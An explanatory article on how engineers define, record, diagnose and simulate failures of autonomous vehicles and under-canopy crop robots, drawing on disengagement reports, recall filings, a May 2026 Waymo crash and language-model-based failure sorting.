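# Designing autonomous vehicles and farm robots that learn from their failures

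## What counts as a failure and how it can change a design

Autonomous vehicles and farm robots sense their surroundings, then plan and carry out their own movements without a person steering. They also fail, often in ways their designers did not foresee. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz sorted reports from about 450 deployments of the underwater robot Sentry, starting from the premise that failures of autonomous robots are inevitable. If they are right, engineers need to use failures to improve their designs as well as try to prevent them. To do so, they first need to define failure, so that they know what to count, search for and repair.

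### A driverless taxi and a crop robot

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the American market for driverless taxis. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas with a commercial Waymo service at the start of September 2026, and Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October. Each car carries cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Software uses these signals and a stored map to estimate the car's position, identify other road users, predict where they will go over the next few seconds and plan a path and a speed. The car steers and brakes to follow this plan, which the software keeps revising. Nobody sits in the driver's seat, but remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck.

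TerraSentia is a four-wheeled robot that weighs 15 kg and is 0.31 m wide. It drives under the crop canopy, the roof of leaves that corn forms in summer, and collects data on the plants' traits. Plant breeders want this data from many plots, and *Breaking the field phenotyping bottleneck in maize with autonomous robots* (2025) describes the measuring as slow, expensive and a major obstacle to better yields. *Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (Ji, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how the robot navigates. The robot has a forward-facing camera and a lidar that scans one horizontal plane, returning 1,081 distances across an arc of 270 degrees. A controller plans a short sequence of motions, the robot begins to execute it, and the controller plans again from the new position.

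The reference speed in their tests was 0.6 m per second, a slow walk, but the robot has little room for error. Ji, Vuppala and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection for Unstructured and Uncertain Environments*, report that the lane between rows is 0.8 m wide, which leaves about 25 cm on each side of the robot. Satellite positioning is little help at that scale. *Lessons from Deploying CropFollow++* (2024), on a camera-based navigation system for robots of this kind, explains that satellite signals reach the receiver by several paths under the canopy, which makes positioning inaccurate, and that clutter makes lidar readings noisy.

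### Failures, rescues and limits

A *failure* is a state in which the system breaks a safety requirement or cannot continue its task without human help. A taxi that hits a cyclist has failed, and so has one that sits in a traffic lane until a technician arrives. A TerraSentia stuck against a corn stalk has failed even if every part of it still works. Ji and colleagues used nearly the same test in 2022, defining a failure mode as a state in which the robot cannot continue the specified navigation task without human help. They class it as anomalous when the robot turns into the neighbouring row through a gap where several plants are missing, even if it touches nothing, because the specified task was to follow the first row.

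The definition does not specify a cause. Thierauf and Scheutz's taxonomy separates cause, condition and effect, which is useful on land too. For example, a taxi motionless at a junction is an effect, and the cause might be a dirty sensor or a police officer's hand signal that the software misread.

A *near failure* is a state from which failure is likely unless the system or a person changes course. A taxi closing on a stopped van with just enough road left to brake is in a near failure, as is a TerraSentia whose planned path runs into the stalks. Ji and colleagues define the idea for the robot so that a program can compute it. Let *y*ₜ equal 1 if the robot is in a failed state at time step *t*, and 0 otherwise. The motion that begins at *t* is anomalous if any of the values *y*ₜ, *y*ₜ₊₁, …, *y*ₜ₊T₋₁ equals 1, where T is the number of steps in the prediction window. They set T to 10 and spaced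 the points on the path 0.2 m apart, so the window covers about two metres, or a little over three seconds of driving. A failure predictor, a program that estimates how likely the system is to fail soon, has to raise its warning inside that window.

A *disengagement* is a switch from autonomous operation to human control, whether the person or the system starts it. An *intervention* is any human action that corrects, stops or resets the system during its task. The two often occur together. When TerraSentia failed during data collection, the person with it switched off the autonomy, moved the robot back to the centre line and switched the autonomy on again. Switching off the autonomy was the disengagement, and the whole sequence was the intervention. On the road, one more easily happens without the other. A test driver who grabs the wheel disengages the system, while a remote worker who tells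 a stalled taxi which lane to use intervenes without taking control.

Counting disengagements, the occasions when a car's self-driving system is switched off, doesn't measure failure directly. California long required companies that test autonomous cars to report them, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replaced that requirement in its 2026 rules. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old measure risked overloading the department with reports of routine disengagements that had no bearing on safety. According to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the department instead wants reports of cases in which a test driver took over because of a system failure that affected the driving. This comes closer to counting failures, but someone must now judge which takeovers qualify, and the manufacturer that files the report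 makes the first judgement.

Field researchers still use human interventions to measure failure. In *Learned Visual Navigation for Under-Canopy Agricultural Robots*, Sivakumar, Modi and colleagues (2021) reported that their camera-based system, CropFollow, averaged 485 m per intervention, compared with 286 m for a lidar-based system, in tests covering more than 25 km.

All such numbers depend on where the machine runs. The *operating domain*, which engineers usually call the "operational design domain", is the set of roads, fields, weather, speeds and times in which a system is approved to run on its own. Waymo's domain includes its service areas in those 13 metropolitan regions, and a regulator can shrink it. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists limits on location, speed, weather and fleet size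 among the department's new powers. Much of the limit on TerraSentia's domain comes from the robot's size. *LeCropFollow* (Tommaselli, Affonso and colleagues, 2026) sets its simulated rows 0.75 m apart because commercial corn uses that spacing and it suits the robot's dimensions. Designers choose the domain early because the safety requirements follow from it, as the University of York's *Robust and resilient. Designing safe automated driving systems* (2020) points out. For example, a car that never exceeds 50 km/h needs less sensing range than one that drives on motorways.

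A *fallback* is what the system does when it can no longer continue normally. A taxi pulls over or, if it finds no space, stops in its lane. For the crop robot, Ji and colleagues in 2020 matched responses to three kinds of trouble. The robot can reverse and plan a new path after colliding with the row, call for help when an obstacle is too large to cross, or increase motor torque to drive over a fallen stem or a stone. A taxi that stops in its lane may avoid a collision but block the street, so it matters that California's rules, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech summarises them, cover reports of immobilised vehicles as well as collisions.

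*Robustness* is how well the system avoids failure when conditions differ from those its designers planned for. A car tuned on dry streets, for example, may have to cope with snow, a practical concern for Waymo, whose service reached Denver in September 2026. Farm robots face harder conditions in late summer, when leaves hide much of the row. In *Demonstrating CropFollow++*, Sivakumar, Gasparino and colleagues (2024) ran the old and new versions of their navigation system for about 1.9 km each in such conditions and counted 33 collisions with the old version and 13 with the new.

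*Effectiveness* is how much of its task the system completes in a given time. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, with nearly half of the miles driven without a passenger. For a crop robot, effectiveness is naturally measured in rows per hour. At 0.6 m per second, a 100 m row takes under three minutes, and three one-minute stops more than double that time. A robot that stopped for every hanging leaf would rarely crash, but it would measure very few plants.

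### Failures that lie between the machine and other people

Both machines are *interactive*, meaning that what other people do depends on what the machine does, and this makes the causes of a failure harder to find. In lecture slides on safety engineering, Dietterich (2025) considers a truck on a freeway when another vehicle cuts in from the left, and lists the outcomes to avoid: a front, rear or side collision, or leaving the road. If the truck brakes too gently, it hits the vehicle ahead. If it brakes hard, a driver behind who expected it to keep rolling may run into it. In the second case, every sensor and brake on the truck could meet its specification. The fault is the mismatch between the truck's braking and the other driver's expectation, and testing the components one at a time will not reveal it.

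If a robot in a corn field calls for help too often, its supervisor can learn to ignore the calls. When the robot then gets stuck and does need help, it stays stuck, even though its detector and radio both worked.

A 2018 literature review by Honig and Oron-Gilad, cited in *Working with Troubles & Failures* by Förster et al., found that research on human–robot interaction dealt mostly with technical failures and seldom with human error. Förster et al. add that most of the experiments stage the failure at a chosen moment under controlled conditions. Staged failures are easier to study, but researchers learn little from them about how trouble builds up between a machine and the people around it over a working day.

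### Structured roads and unstructured fields

The same definition of failure is much easier to apply on a road than in a field. Katherine Driggs-Campbell, who leads a research group on interactive robots at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, discussed this contrast in a series of talks in 2021 and 2022, including two keynotes at workshops of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *Fantastic Failures and Where to Find Them* (2021) and *Failure Identification for Semi- and Unstructured Robot Environments* (2022). In the abstract for a Stanford University seminar in the same series, *Failures & Where to Find Them*, she argues that the right way to assess safety depends on how structured the environment is.

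Structure here means regularities that an engineer can write down before the machine sets out. In driving, these include lanes, signals, right-of-way rules and workable models of how drivers and pedestrians move. They let an engineer define a failure in advance ("the car touches a pedestrian"), build a simulator that checks for it and have a program search for situations that cause it. Adaptive stress testing does this search by steering a simulation towards likely failures. In Dietterich's truck example, the acceptable risk of death is one in 100 million hours. The law also defines failures. Inside Global Tech reports that since July 2026 Californian police may issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an autonomous vehicle apparently break a traffic rule, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

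Failure is harder to define in advance in a corn field, which has no equivalent of a traffic code. Tommaselli and colleagues describe irregular planting, erosion and large gaps in the vegetation, and they cite an earlier finding that such features cause about half of the failures of autonomy under the canopy. Engineers can't easily collect enough failures to learn a definition from examples, because, as *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes, provoking failures can damage the robot. For such places, Driggs-Campbell proposes using unusual behaviour as a proxy for failures that nobody could specify beforehand. A program learns what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it. Driggs-Campbell's group, the HCA Lab, was already presenting this method alongside stress testing in 2020, with stress testing done in simulation and anomaly detection during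 operation.

Unusualness is an imperfect proxy for failure. A leaf across the camera is unusual but mostly harmless, while a smooth drive into the wrong row may look ordinary. In 2022, Ji and colleagues tied their detector more closely to actual failures by training it on records of when the robot was running normally and when it had failed and needed a person. This makes the supervisor's judgement part of the definition of failure, so an impatient supervisor will produce more recorded failures than a patient one.

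The contrast between road and field is also a matter of degree. Crop rows are regularly spaced, and in *AdaCropFollow*, by Sivakumar, Magistri and colleagues, the program reuses its own predictions as training examples only when they fit the known distance between rows. On roads, events that no rule book covers keep happening. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* objects to companies that dismiss such events as rare, and calls for each one to be met with both an operational response to limit the danger and an engineering response to change the design.

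### From failure to redesign

Engineers respond to failures in a cycle of seven steps. They *record* what the machine sensed, planned and did around a failure, and *diagnose* the cause. They *search* in simulation for related failures that have not happened yet. They build a program to *predict* the failure while the machine is running, and decide how the machine should *respond* to a warning, for instance by slowing down, stopping or asking for help. Then they *repair* the system, which may mean new training data, different software or hardware, or a smaller operating domain. Last, they *check* that the repair works and has not caused a new failure elsewhere. The machine then goes back to work, and the cycle starts again after the next unexpected failure.

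Few projects cover the whole cycle, but several combine parts of it. *From Perception Logs to Failure Modes* (2025) groups logged failures into categories that people can interpret, then uses them to choose new training data and improve warnings during operation. MIT (2023) announced a method that searches simulated systems for failures and proposes fixes before deployment.

How engineers diagnose a failure affects how they change the design, as work on navigation under the crop canopy shows. CropFollow++ reduces each camera image to three points: the vanishing point of the row and the places where the left and right crop lines meet the bottom of the picture. *AdaCropFollow* attributes many of CropFollow++'s failures to unfamiliar light and plant appearance, so it adjusts the vision model using less than a minute of unlabelled driving data from the new field. Tommaselli and colleagues attribute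 failures to the three-point representation. A map of where each point might lie also carries information about uncertainty, which is valuable when there is a gap in the row. Reducing the map to single points discards that information. Their planner uses the whole map, and they report 2.4 times fewer failures of this type than with the point-based method. Both diagnoses may be right for different failures, but engineers could not distinguish those failures from a log that recorded only "collision".

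A machine that comes out of this process well can be called *trustworthy*, meaning here that it is reliable within stated limits and that others can examine the evidence for this. The operating domain states the limits. As evidence, regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by data, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that California's 2026 rules require one. Good evidence does not ensure that people's trust is calibrated to how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand, but outsiders can hardly begin to judge reliability without it. Herger notes that Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes, and Bloomberg had to estimate them city by city. A count of failures means little unless it is divided by the distance driven, which California's new rules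 at least require companies to report.

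## Recording failures and finding their causes

Dividing failures by distance gives a useful rate only if the failures were recorded, and every recording method misses some. A self-driving taxi's software log can contain every path the planner chose but nothing about what a police officer meant by a wave. Companies file crash reports because rules require them to, but no rule requires a report when a cyclist swerves in time to avoid a crash. Engineers looking for causes need to know how each record was made, because they are unlikely to fix problems it leaves out.

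### Who records what

Onboard logs hold the most detail. For *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (2026), Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich drove a Volkswagen van with Autoware, an open-source self-driving software package. They stored sensor data, the vehicle's state and selected messages between parts of the software, enough to preserve each part's main inputs and outputs. An engineer can see from such a log that the detector reported a bus at one moment and no bus at the next. The log does not record what the safety driver noticed or feared, so the Munich team suggests adding short notes or audio from the people on board.

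Someone also has to find the parts of the recordings worth reviewing, usually by looking for disengagements or hard braking. This search would miss a car that drives smoothly past an officer's stop signal, because it produces neither. The Munich team counted only disengagements that a person started, because their system could not detect when it was outside its limits.

Manufacturers report their own disengagements. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, describes California's old rules, under which companies reported disengagements once a year and crashes within ten business days, in whatever format they chose. One Volkswagen entry gave a test driver's reaction time as nearly four hours, which the researchers suspect is a mistake. The 2026 rules count only takeovers prompted by a system failure, so companies no longer have to report takeovers made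 out of caution, nor do they have to report mistakes the test driver never noticed.

The manufacturer's wording can also hide a cause. Banerjee and colleagues describe a Waymo prototype in Mountain View that signalled a right turn, stopped, and then crept forward so its sensors could cover the crossing traffic. The driver behind thought it was starting the turn and ran into it. Waymo's report gave the cause as a "recklessly behaving road user". Banerjee and colleagues accept that the other driver was legally at fault, but they assign the prototype a significant share of the responsibility. An engineer searching the reports for trouble with creeping at junctions would not find this collision.

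A federal standing order, first issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 2021, requires companies to report crashes in which automated driving was active at the time or shortly before. The June 2025 version gives them five days to report serious crashes and lets them report most minor ones monthly. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a typical entry, from San Francisco in May 2026. It lists a Waymo Jaguar with automated driving engaged, a collision with a pickup truck, a speed of 0 mph, property damage and no reported injuries, followed by a short narrative with the day and street names redacted. Such entries are useful for counting crashes but much less useful for diagnosing them, because a narrative of the traffic doesn't show what the software detected or planned. The order also doesn't cover failures without a crash, such as a taxi blocking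 a fire engine.

Recall filings come closer to stating a cause. A manufacturer must send NHTSA a report describing a safety defect and its remedy within five working days of determining that the defect exists. When Waymo recalled cars over flooded roads in 2026 before it had finished a remedy, NHTSA wrote to ask for the missing description of the remedy. Because the deadline runs from the manufacturer's own decision, a filing can come months after the first failure. It can also leave the cause uncertain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on Waymo cars in freeway construction zones, states that the software prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. These two causes would need different repairs. The school bus filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is more useful to an outside engineer because it mentions a design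 feature meant to keep the cars from holding up buses.

Outsiders catch some failures that companies miss or do not disclose. NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo cars and school buses after a media report of a single incident. According to The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*, the Austin school district cited 20 illegal passes since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's schools knew of at least six. A school district can readily notice cars passing its buses but is unlikely to notice other failures. It also doesn't know how many stopped buses the cars encountered, so it can't calculate how often they pass illegally.

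Official investigators can ask for more information. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is trying to determine the probable cause of a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car struck a child. In its early account, the board reported that a remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, which a bystander could hardly have known. But the board investigates only a small share of road crashes.

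On a farm, the person walking with the robot usually records its failures by noting each intervention. These notes can later serve as training labels for a failure predictor. However, the person may not note that the robot brushed against a plant if it recovered, and will not note a turn into the wrong row if they were watching another machine. Many failures are caused by ordinary features of a corn field, such as gaps between the plants, and a person who meets these every few hundred metres has little reason to write more than "stuck".

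### Two studies of disengagements

When Banerjee and colleagues published their study in 2018, California's reports were the only public data they knew of on failures of autonomous cars. The reports covered September 2014 to November 2016, when 144 cars from 12 manufacturers drove 1,116,605 miles in autonomous mode and had 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. The researchers turned the scanned reports into text, built a dictionary of phrases that recurred in them, and checked the dictionary by hand. A program then gave each disengagement the fault tag that shared the most keywords with its description. The researchers sorted the tags into faults of the machine-learning system, faults of the computing system (such as crashed software or a broken sensor) and unknown causes.

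They attributed 64% of disengagements to machine learning. Perception, the part of the software that interprets sensor data, accounted for about 44%, and planning and control for about 20%. Roughly another third came from the computing system. The result fits the common view that an autonomous car's hardware mostly works and the hard part is understanding what is happening on the street, which helps explain why people quote it.

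It is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the researchers classified outside events such as construction zones, emergency vehicles and bad weather as perception problems, because the car has to interpret them from sensor data. They therefore also attributed a disengagement "for a recklessly behaving road user" to machine learning, even if the software had detected that road user correctly.

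The bigger problem is that the published breakdown of causes leaves out Mercedes-Benz, Bosch and GM Cruise, which together reported 3,711 of the 5,328 disengagements. Banerjee and colleagues also excluded Tesla, because nearly all of its entries lacked a usable cause. That leaves Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo, with 1,431 disengagements. Weighting these four companies' percentages by their counts reproduces the published 64%, so that figure seems to describe a little over a quarter of the disengagements. The companies also differ so much that an average describes neither Delphi, where machine learning accounts for 88% of disengagements, nor Volkswagen, where it accounts for 3% and most were computer faults.

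Seegert and colleagues worked on a much smaller scale but could look inside the software. Over four days in September 2025, their van made 26 trips, covering 236 km on a suburban route of up to 9.9 km with city streets, rural roads and a stretch of highway. A safety driver sat at the wheel, and a remote operator could also step in. The researchers counted 30 disengagements. For each one, an expert reviewed the recording, looked for the chain of causes and chose a main cause.

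| Main cause | Disengagements | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 (40%) | The software lost an object that was still there (8) or misread a traffic light (4) |
| Planning | 8 (26.7%) | The van got stuck behind vehicles parked in its lane (6) or met a vehicle that others had hidden (2) |
| Safety driver | 6 (20%) | The driver took over although the van was behaving safely and legally |
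| Hardware | 3 (10%) | The connection between software and vehicle failed |
| Localisation | 1 (3.3%) | The estimated position drifted by about 2 m on the highway |

The expert also graded each event by severity. In a *critical safety failure*, an accident was highly probable if the driver had not intervened. In a *precautionary* case, the software misbehaved but would probably have recovered. The other grades are a traffic violation with no immediate danger, a deadlock in which the van stopped safely but could not continue, and a false positive, meaning an unnecessary takeover. A plain count gives all of these the same weight. A van waiting behind a parked car is mainly a nuisance, but two of the three hardware faults happened while the van was steering and nearly put it into the edge of the road.

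Most of these failures involved things a driver meets on an ordinary trip to work, such as parked cars, a bus and red lights. Small error rates also add up over a trip. The van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights (98.7%) without a disengagement, but a full circuit has 13 lights, so at that rate about 15% of circuits would include a traffic light failure. The van had four such failures in 26 trips, which is also about 15%.

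Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the grading depends on one person's judgement. Their definition of failure excludes faults that occur before the van switches to autonomous mode. They dropped two further trips because they knew the lidar-based object detection was not working. These exclusions are reasonable when the aim is to test the software, but a passenger would have counted those trips as failures.

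### Why the rates do not make a ranking

Thirty disengagements in 236 km is 0.127 per km, or one every 7.9 km. With so few events, chance matters. If disengagements occur independently at a constant rate λ per km, the number *N* over a distance *D* follows a Poisson distribution:

P(*N* = *n*) = e^(−λ*D*) (λ*D*)ⁿ / *n*!

The 95% interval for the disengagement rate is 0.086 to 0.181 per km, or one disengagement every 11.7 km to one every 5.5 km. If the true rate were at the lower limit, a test of this length would produce 30 or more disengagements only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit it would produce 30 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

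Even that range is probably too narrow, because the events were not independent. The van drove the same streets repeatedly, and all six parked-vehicle deadlocks happened in the final segment of the route. One delivery van parked there for an afternoon could add several disengagements to the total, and the test van might have had no such deadlocks in a different suburb.

Waymo's figures in the old Californian data look incomparably better. Its cars had 464 disengagements in 1,060,200 miles, about one every 3,700 km. Seegert and colleagues read their own higher rate partly as a sign of the distance between open-source and commercial software, and some of the gap must be real. Nobody can say how much, however. A reported rate *r* mixes several things:

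*r* = λ*p* + *u*

Here λ is the true rate of failures on the roads driven, *p* is the share of failures that the reporting rule captures, and *u* is the rate of reported disengagements in which nothing had failed. In Munich, *u* was 6 in 236 km, and excluding them lowers the reported rate from 0.127 to 0.102 per km. Nervous drivers raise *u*, a narrow reading of "failure" lowers *p*, and harder roads raise λ even if the software stays the same. The published number is only *r*, which does not give λ, *p* and *u* separately.

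Bosch reported 2,067 disengagements in 1,918 miles, which is more than one per mile and roughly 2,500 times Waymo's rate. But Bosch classed all of them as part of planned tests. Banerjee and colleagues think the disengagements arose naturally during those tests. Even so, a company that seeks out difficult situations on a short route will record more disengagements per mile than one that is building up mileage.

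Crash rates have the same weakness. Banerjee and colleagues calculated that human drivers were between 15 and 4,000 times less likely to have an accident per mile than the autonomous cars of the companies that reported accidents. As they mention in a footnote, their figure for human drivers covered only crashes on highways and freeways, while the companies had to report every autonomous car crash on every type of road. Most of the reported accidents were minor, and most happened at low speed near city junctions, so the difference in rates is partly a result of the different reporting rules.

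Failure rates for crop robots are hard to compare even within a single research group. Sivakumar and colleagues reported 485 m per intervention for CropFollow in 2021 and one collision every 58 m for the older system in the 2024 demonstration. This eightfold difference doesn't show that the robot got worse, because the plants were different and the first figure counts interventions while the second counts collisions.

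The most reliable comparison is between a system and its own earlier version, on the same route and with the same definition of a disengagement. Banerjee and colleagues found that Waymo's median disengagement rate fell nearly eightfold over the three calendar years in the data. This is better evidence of progress than any ranking of companies, though it assumes that Waymo's cars drove on similar roads throughout.

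### From a log to a cause

A rate can show that a machine needs repair, but to choose the repair, an engineer has to know what went wrong first. The engineer starts by putting the sensor data, the list of detected objects, the planned path, the commands to the wheels and the person's actions on one timeline. In one of the Munich cases, the software was tracking a bus that stood ahead of the van, then lost track of it although the bus had not moved. The planner then treated the lane as empty and commanded the van to accelerate, and the safety driver took over.

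Next, the engineer looks for the first wrong decision, meaning the earliest output that was wrong given the input available at that moment. When the van accelerated towards a bus, the planner was responding correctly to input that showed an empty lane, so the error was in perception. In another case, the van was turning left across traffic when an oncoming car emerged from behind a bus, too late for the van to brake. The safety driver might have described both events in the same words, but in the second the perception output was right, because no sensor on the van could have seen the car. Seegert and colleagues assign this failure to planning, since the planner could not allow for vehicles that might be hidden.

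The engineer then tests the explanation by changing the suspect output and running the software again. In the first case, the engineer puts the bus back into the object list. If the planner now keeps the van where it is, the lost track was enough to cause the failure. If the van still accelerates, something else is also wrong. A recording works for this test only for a short time, because once the replayed van does something the real one did not, the recorded movements of other drivers no longer reliably show what they would have done. The engineer then needs a simulator.

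Some failures remain unexplained. When the van's estimated position drifted on the highway, the Munich team could not tell whether the sensor measurements were wrong or the software had processed them incorrectly. They suspect the satellite receiver because the fault occurred only once.

Finally, the engineer collects similar cases, because one lost bus might be a fluke, but eight lost objects in 236 km point to a weakness worth repairing. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* describes how Waymo's Field Safety Committee also reviewed six events from April 2026 together before the company issued a recall over closed lanes.

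### The crash of 8 May 2026

Waymo's recall over manual traffic control, number 26E087, shows how much the diagnosis of a failure depends on where an engineer places the first error. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* recounts the events from the company's filing. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo taxi approached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped completely at the stop line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. The junction seemed clear, so the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstacle.

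The first half of this timeline contains no mistake. The software stopped the car when it should have, so it probably detected the officer and interpreted the gesture. The first wrong decision therefore falls between the officer disappearing from view and the car setting off, and three labels could describe it.

| Label | First wrong output | Repair | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
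| Perception | The object list dropped an officer who was still there | Keep tracking people through short interruptions, and train on half-hidden officers | The officer stays hidden for longer than the tracker allows |
| Memory | The instruction to stop lapsed when the officer was out of view | Store the instruction until something cancels it | The officer leaves for good and the car blocks the lane |
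| Planning | The car entered a junction that it could not fully see | Edge forward, or wait until the hidden area is visible | The car still disobeys the officer, only more slowly |

Repairing perception is the most familiar kind of fix, since it mostly takes more training examples and a better tracker. But if a lorry hid the officer completely, more training would not have let the cameras see them. The car might also have kept the officer in its object list as a person temporarily out of sight, but moved off because the gesture was no longer visible. An engineer could check the log for this in a few minutes. If the officer was still in the list when the car started moving, perception was not the cause.

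Storing the officer's instruction in the taxi's memory fixes that case, but the design must also specify when the instruction ends. A wave from the officer should cancel it, and perhaps a message from remote staff should too. But officers also drive away without waving anyone on. A taxi that kept the instruction forever would become one of the immobilised vehicles that California now wants reported.

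Repairing the planning would also help at junctions without police. The hidden vehicle resembles the one in Munich that emerged from behind a bus, and a car that treats every blind spot as a possible source of traffic would have approached both more carefully. Such a car might have avoided the crash on 8 May while still driving off against a police officer's signal.

Any of the three changes might have prevented this collision, so the replay test alone cannot settle the matter, and engineers have to vary the scene. They can remove the obstacle and the other vehicle and see whether the car still leaves while the officer is hidden. If it does, it has failed even without a collision, because ignoring the officer breaks a safety requirement. They can also keep the obstacle and remove the officer to see whether the car enters blind junctions in general. A third version, in which the officer really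 does leave, tests whether a repaired car eventually drives on.

Based on the public account, a memory failure is the most likely explanation for the first error, because the car obeyed the signal and moved only after losing sight of the person who gave it. TecnoAndroid draws the same conclusion, and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* also suggests that the car forgot the order, but both inferred this from the sequence of events without having the log. The car's blind entry into the junction seems to be a second fault that should be fixed separately.

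Waymo has not said publicly which part of the software it changed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* quotes the company as aiming to strengthen how its cars handle junctions with manual traffic control, which would fit any row of the table. Waymo started updating the cars in mid-September and had finished by the time it filed the recall on 19 November, 195 days after the crash. TecnoAndroid attributes part of the delay to discussions with NHTSA about how the cars should respond to hand signals. The recall appears to cover the entire fleet, which Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts at 4,488 cars. An engineer at another company who relied on recall filings would not have learned of the problem until Waymo filed.

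Other companies' cars will meet the same situation. CarPro's *nhtsa to driverless cars get out of the way* describes a letter in which NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are edge cases that developers can deal with later. Police direct traffic after crashes, at roadworks and outside football matches while lorries drive past.

### Sorting failures automatically

An expert can read through 30 disengagements in a few days. A large fleet produces far more recordings than that, and most of the effort of diagnosis goes into watching them. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) use language models to do much of this work. They aim to derive a *failure taxonomy*, a set of failure categories, from the recordings without anyone defining the categories beforehand.

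The method first removes repetitive frames from a clip around each failure. It keeps the frame at the moment of failure, then moves backwards and forwards in time, keeping a frame only if it differs enough from the last one it kept. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, then describes the scene and the robot's behaviour and proposes a cause. Gupta and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for this step.

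A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, sorts the written explanations into categories and gives each category a name, a description and keywords. Because the result depends on how the request is worded, the model repeats the sorting with several different wordings and merges the results into one taxonomy. It then assigns each failure to the categories that fit best and flags any failure that fits none. The flagged failures may be the most valuable to an engineer because they can include new kinds of failure.

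Gupta and colleagues tested the method on RoboFail, a collection of recordings of robots failing at kitchen tasks, with the causes labelled by experts. A language model judged that the method's explanations agreed with the experts' in 76% of the simulated cases and 57% of the real ones. The merged taxonomy scored a perfect 1.0 for coverage of the experts' eight categories, compared with an average of 0.90 for a single round of sorting and 0.625 for BERTopic, an established program for grouping texts by topic. When the model assigned individual failures to categories, its F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, was about 86%.

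The perfect coverage is compatible with the 76% because a few correct examples are enough to establish a category, so a list of categories can be complete even if a quarter of the explanations behind it are wrong. The size of each category is less reliable because it depends on the individual explanations, and for real robots more than 40% of those disagreed with the expert. This matters when an engineer decides what to repair first by counting the cases in each category.

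For driving, Gupta and colleagues used 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near crashes. The videos were of human drivers because the researchers had no public collection of failures from autonomous cars. The method produced groups such as rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations at junctions and unsafe lane changes. These correspond closely to a typology that the US Department of Transportation already uses, which is good evidence that the groups make sense. However, they are types of crash, and dashcam video doesn't record what a car's software detected or planned. In the kitchen tests, the model also received the robot's plan, which helped it distinguish a bad plan from a good plan badly carried out.

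The model would probably group a video of the 8 May crash with other cases of poor visibility, which would help an engineer examine all the cases in which something blocked the view. But the group would mix perception, memory and planning errors, and only the software logs could separate them. If Waymo's engineers want a taxonomy that leads to repairs, they need to give the model the object lists and planned paths along with the video.

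When one neural network handles most of a system's processing, engineers can sometimes act on a failure knowing only its category. Gupta and colleagues also studied a simulated wheeled robot that navigates offices using a camera. Its collisions fell into groups such as thin protruding objects, featureless walls and misjudged narrow gaps, some of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Without having to establish which step inside the network had gone wrong, the team collected extra training data in places with these features, and the failure rate on the sampled routes fell from 46% to 18%. The same amount of data from evenly spread locations reduced it only to 34%.

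## Searching simulation for failures that have not yet happened

To find failures before they happen on a road, engineers run the driving software in a simulator, where a program controls the other road users and a crash hurts nobody. They could replay the 8 May crash with the lorry hiding the police officer for one second or for ten, or with the crossing car arriving a little later, and see which versions end in a collision. There are too many versions to try them all, so the engineers have to choose which ones to run.

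### Why random simulation misses rare failures

The simplest method is Monte Carlo simulation, which generates scenarios at random. Engineers specify how likely each movement or sensor error is, and a program samples from those probabilities and counts the failures. If a run fails with probability *p*, the first failure takes 1/*p* runs on average, but estimating *p* takes many more. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives roughly 1/(*p*ε²) as the number of runs needed for a relative error of ε. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, estimating *p* to within 10% takes about ten million runs.

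*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this problem from tests of a commercial self-driving truck's planning software. Torc Robotics, an autonomous trucking company, funded the work, and three of its staff are co-authors. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The researchers ran the scenario 2,000 times, which took 26 hours, and saw no collisions. At 95% confidence, the true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 670 runs.

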